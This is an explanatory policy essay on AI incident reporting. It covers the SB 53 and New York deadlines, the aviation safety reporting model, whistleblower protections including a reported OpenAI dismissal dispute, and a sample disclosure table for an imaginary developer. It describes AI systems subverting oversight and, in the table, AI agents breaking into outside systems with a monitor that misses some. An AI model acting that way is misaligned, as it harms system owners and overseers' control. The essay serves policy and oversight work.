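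SB 53 avoids the crudest version of this mistake by penalising a failure to report rather than the incident itself. But its 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company can avoid the deadline by not looking. New York's 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to postpone a conclusion, but someone must still have seen the evidence. The frameworks partly address this, because they must describe how the company identifies incidents. A developer that promised to monitor its agents and then did not could be fined.

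A fine for concealing an incident also has to exceed what the company would lose by reporting it. If a report would cost a company $20 million in lost business, a $1 million fine would not deter concealment even if the company were certain to get caught.

### How aviation protects reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

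The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of their mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. If the FAA learns of a violation by other means, it will generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days. It does not waive penalties for crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or for pilots with another violation in the past five years.

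NASA's reporting system gives the person who knows most about an error a reason to report it. But NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how often errors happen. A regulator that adopted this approach for AI could not rank developers by their reports and would have to get error rates from audits instead.

Like the aviation system, the state laws keep incident reports confidential. Unlike it, they offer no reduced penalty to companies that report themselves, and their narrow definition of an incident excludes nearly all near misses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect confidential figures on cases in which AI systems subvert oversight, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI developers. Incidents should not be kept secret from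 their victims, such as Services Australia in the Medicare case.

### Staff who raise concerns

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

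These protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. An earlier draft covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. Disclosures to journalists and outside evaluators are not protected.

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had dismissed three evaluators, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

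The three researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A developer has good reasons to control sensitive information, some of which could help attackers. But even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may conclude that speaking frankly to evaluators is dangerous, which would make future evaluations less informative. Developers could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an evaluation starts, on what staff may tell evaluators, and by letting someone outside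 management decide disputed cases.

### A model entry

A published figure is much easier to check, and harder to manipulate, if its definition and history appear beside it. The following entry for an imaginary developer illustrates this for one indicator of harm by AI agents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Break-ins: an agent enters an outside system, or changes or copies data there, without the owner's permission. Attempts that a barrier stopped are listed separately. |
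| Numerator | 12 confirmed break-ins |
| Denominator | 40 million agent tasks, which gives 0.30 break-ins per million |
| Period | July to September 2027, by date of the break-in, as known on 31 October |
| Scope | All agents in training, testing and internal use, but not customers' agents |
| Baseline | April to June: 15 break-ins in 30 million tasks, or 0.50 per million, as known on 31 July |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.52 per million. The monitor caught 40 of 50 simulated break-ins, so the true number is probably higher. |
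| Who checked it | An outside firm recounted the cases from the logs and ran the simulated break-ins. It did not check whether the logs were complete. |
| Changes since the last report | The count now includes training runs, which added 2 break-ins and 5 million tasks. |

Using the same one-month delay for both quarters prevents late discoveries from creating a false improvement. Without the training runs, the latest quarter had 10 break-ins in 35 million tasks, or 0.29 per million, compared with 0.50 before. With so few cases, this large apparent fall could easily be due to chance. If the monitor misses a fifth of real break-ins, the 12 confirmed cases imply about 15 actual break-ins.
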